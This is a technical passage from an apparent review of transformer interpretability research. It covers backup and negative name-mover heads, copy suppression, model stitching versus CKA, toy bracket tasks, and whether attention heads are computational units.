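Two other heads attend to the names but write in the opposite direction. With the sign of their OV products flipped, they scored 98% on the copying test, compared with 12% for an average head. They are a natural counterpart to the sign-flipped copy in earlier sections, but they are not exact copies of the name movers.

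The circuit also has the reverse case, where heads with different attention patterns send the same signal. At the second "John", two heads attend to the first "John", and two induction heads attend to the word after it. Both pairs pass on the *position* of the first "John", which later heads use to make the name movers attend less to that name.

To confirm this, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of both pairs with outputs from other sentences. Changing the position reduced the gap between the names at least 88% as much as replacing the later heads' output did. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also describes the later heads' signal as mainly about position. So these induction heads, usually known for copying a token, here signal a position in the text. Wang and colleagues did not work out how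 the heads produce this signal.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The gap between the two names fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. The researchers labelled the eight with the largest effect "backup name movers".

Before the ablation, four of the backup heads closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended more to "John" and copied it, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Heads that can fill the same role after an ablation may therefore do quite different things in the intact model.

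Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant components. They think redundancy is more likely to appear when we look at only a narrow part of the training data. Sentences about two people and a shop are a very narrow part, so two heads that are interchangeable on them could function differently on other text.

The type of ablation also matters. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three different names. This removes information about which name to predict but keeps the information that a name should come next, so a head that contributed only the latter would seem to do nothing. Setting the output to zero would remove both but gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the head's average output.

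### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines how one of the two negative heads, head 7 in layer 10, behaves on ordinary web text. In the sentence "All's fair in love and war", earlier layers of GPT2-small predict that "love" will follow "and", because "love" has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head discourages repetition, and it writes against the right answer in Wang's task because that answer happens to be a repeated word.

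The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. The researchers also removed everything the head does except suppress tokens the model was already predicting. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, measured by how much the predicted probabilities changed.

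The copy-suppression account also shows that name movers attend to "Mary" because earlier heads have directed their attention away from "John", whereas negative heads attend to that name because the name movers are already predicting it. As the table shows, the two attention patterns look alike only while the name movers are working.

| Type of head | Effect of attending to a name | Attention to the correct name after removal of the name movers |
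|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Promotes it | (Removed) |
| Negative head | Suppresses it | Falls |
| Backup head | Promotes it | Rises |

Both changes help the model recover. Suppose a negative head reduces the correct name's lead by 2 in the intact model and by 0.5 after the ablation. It contributes 1.5 to the recovery without favouring the correct name. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution in this way, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the recovery. If we judged heads only by how much they compensate, we would group negative heads, which suppress names, with backup heads, which promote them.

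The two negative heads can also partly replace each other. Once one has suppressed a token, the model predicts it less strongly, so the other suppresses it less. If we remove the first, the second becomes more active. Measuring the damage from removing either head alone will therefore understate how much suppression helps the model.

Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout may contribute, but McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in models trained without it. They did not fully explain the backup heads. Most of these heads responded little when the researchers removed the direction for the correct name from the heads' input, so some other part of the name movers' output must control them.

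### Joining two models

Heads are harder to exchange between models because the models use different coordinates. Model stitching avoids this problem for whole layers by running the early layers of one model, passing the result through a small connecting layer, and feeding it into the later layers of another. If the combined model predicts well, the second model can use what the first computed.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared stitching with CKA on small language models whose MLP layers used different activation functions. Some used GeLU, a common choice, and others used SoLU, which its designers hoped would make neurons easier to interpret. The researchers trained a linear layer to connect each pair of models and kept everything else fixed.

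Brown and colleagues found that feeding GeLU vectors into a SoLU model reduced accuracy less than feeding SoLU vectors into a GeLU model, at every layer they tried. They conclude that the GeLU models may represent more of the information useful for prediction. CKA cannot show this difference because it gives the same score whichever model comes first.

In stitching, training the connecting layer may fail. When both halves come from the same model, the ideal connecting layer changes nothing, so performance shouldn't drop. In practice it did drop, and by more for GeLU models than for SoLU ones. Both mixed combinations did worse than a GeLU model stitched to itself, so difficult training probably doesn't fully explain their lower performance.

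We can work out from the definitions where CKA and stitching should disagree:

| How the second representation differs from the first | CKA | Stitching without a connecting layer | Stitching with a trained linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sign is flipped | 1 | Fails | Works |
| Some directions are stretched greatly | Can be near 0 | Usually fails | Works |
| A small direction that later layers need is missing | Near 1 | Fails | Fails |
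| A direction that later layers ignore has a lot of added noise | Near 0 | Often works | Works |

A trained connecting layer can undo a sign flip, so a test that uses one may not distinguish a head from its negative. We need a connecting layer only when we exchange heads between models, not within one. In that case, a rotation is safer than an arbitrary linear map if we estimate it from the whole residual stream and keep it fixed while we exchange heads.

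In another experiment, Brown and colleagues found that the two methods agreed. They used copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies did about equally well on the usual test, but some relied on grammar while others mostly checked whether the sentences shared words. The second group did badly on sentences designed to expose this shortcut. Because every copy started from the same pretrained model, Brown and colleagues could stitch them together without a connecting layer.

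Joining early layers of one copy to later layers of another reduced accuracy almost not at all. In roughly the last quarter of the network, joins significantly reduced accuracy when the copies came from different groups, but not when they came from the same group. CKA separated the groups in the same layers. Both methods detected the difference using only the ordinary test sentences, on which the intact models performed equally well. This is encouraging for CKA, but the copies came from one model and had barely diverged, so arbitrary coordinates and differences in width couldn't distort the comparison.

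### A task with a known solution

Even when an intervention works, we may not know what a head should be computing. Training a model on an artificial task whose solution we understand can avoid this problem. In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) used sequences of nested brackets of 20 types. At each point, the model has to determine which bracket it may close next.

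*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a hand-written solution that needs two layers with one head each. Take the sequence "[ ( [ ]":

1. The first head attends equally to all brackets so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing one as −1. Its average, combined with the position, gives the nesting depth. The depths here are 1, 2, 3 and 2.
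2. The first MLP layer gives each depth its own direction.
3. The second head looks for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. The current depth is 2, so it finds "(", and the model can close with ")".

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer models of five widths, from 16 to 256, with three runs at each width. The models resembled this solution, and the second head generally attended to the right bracket. If two runs represent depth the same way in that head's queries and keys, we expect them to make the same predictions.

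As the models got wider, CKA between the queries and keys of different runs rose, but on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, their predictions of which bracket to close matched less often. All the runs learned the training task almost perfectly, so the disagreement appeared only when they had to generalise.

Part of the rise in CKA may be a chance effect of width. If two models give each of ten equally common depths a random vector, the earlier estimate for random linear maps puts their CKA at about 0.62 for width 16 and 0.96 for width 256. The wide models would have a high CKA because each gives every depth its own direction. That CKA would not measure where they put unseen depths.

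CKA on queries and keys also can't show whether a head's queries are aligned with its keys. If we rotate all the queries in one model and leave its keys alone, both keep the same CKA with their counterparts in the other model, but the head attends to the wrong brackets. It is better to compare attention patterns here, because they depend on how the queries and keys interact.

Agreement between predictions is also a limited measure because it depends on accuracy. Two models that are each right 99% of the time must agree at least 98% of the time, but at 70% accuracy they could agree as little as 40% of the time. The widest models generalised best early in training and then got worse, so their predictions could disagree more often.

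Friedman and colleagues looked for a component whose similarity followed the predictions more closely, and found one in the output of the second MLP layer. This suggests that the MLP causes some of the differences on deep sequences. But the output of the last MLP layer is only one step from the prediction, so we would expect it to track the prediction better than anything earlier. The comparison is suggestive at best because there were only three runs per width.

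Models that learn the same known task can also have different circuits. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) trained three 12-layer models, with one head per layer, on the same retrieval problem and worked out their circuits by hand. In all three, the first useful head connected the two tokens of each input pair. After that, the circuits were very different, and most heads did nothing useful. A search for counterparts across the models would find one for the first useful head but might find none for the rest.

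### Is a head the right unit?

All of these comparisons assume that a single head performs a definite computation. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tests that assumption on a task where the right computation is known exactly. It trains transformers on sequences generated by several independent hidden processes, or factors. To predict the next token, the model has to keep a separate running estimate for each factor.

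In related work, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers store such factors in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream. If each of five factors needs 3 dimensions, separate subspaces take up only 15 dimensions, while representing every combination would take up $3^5 = 243$.

The workshop paper finds that some heads specialise in one factor, some combine with others to handle one, and some contribute to several. The heads therefore need not divide up in the same way as the factors, with one head or group of heads for each. The arrangement depends on the statistics of the hidden processes, the number of heads available and the course of training.

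A small example shows why the task leaves this open. Suppose a layer has two heads and must update two factors using two earlier tokens, A and B. Factor 1 needs 0.8 of its update from A and 0.2 from B. Factor 2 needs 0.4 from A and 0.6 from B. Here are two layers that both do this:

| Layer and head | Attention to A | Attention to B | Strength of writing to factor 1 | Strength of writing to factor 2 |
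|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, head 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| First layer, head 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Second layer, head 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Second layer, head 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the first layer, each head reads both tokens and writes to one factor. In the second, each head reads one token and writes to both factors. The two layers' total outputs are identical, so either layer could replace the other. But if we replace head 1 in the first layer with head 1 from the second, factor 1 gets nothing from B, and factor 2 gets twice as much from A as it should. If we only exchanged single heads, we would conclude that the two layers do different things.

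The earlier theorem about equivalent attention layers doesn't rule this out, because it applies to layers that agree on every possible input. These two only have to agree when the attention weights take the values in the table.

The workshop paper proposes comparing *effective subspace attention* instead of single attention patterns. This number combines the heads' attention with what their OV products write into a given subspace. In the example, we can multiply each head's attention to a token by how strongly that head writes to a factor, then sum over the heads. For token A and factor 1, this gives $0.8 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.8$ in the first layer and $1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.2 = 0.8$ in the second. The two layers have the same totals for every token and factor, even though their heads differ.

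The artificial task shows that training can produce shared heads, but not how common they are in language models. There is some evidence that language models have them too. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the attention subcomponents of their small language model usually span several heads, and *Beyond Components* reports independent computations superposed within a single head or MLP layer.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* proposes that a model might spread a computation across several heads because what a single head copies from a token depends only on that token. This limitation leads to errors like "keep … in bay". If the right thing to copy also depends on other tokens, several heads have to produce it together.

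*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) argues that models often spread attention computations over several heads, but notes that induction is mostly carried out by single heads, and asks why. Song's exchanges may therefore have worked partly because induction heads depend unusually little on other heads. The same experiment on a behaviour that several heads share would probably need to move those heads together.

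To choose those groups, or to calculate effective subspace attention, we need to know which subspaces matter. We can work this out in advance for an artificial task, but in a language model we would first have to find the subspaces. A poor choice could make two layers look different when they are doing the same thing.
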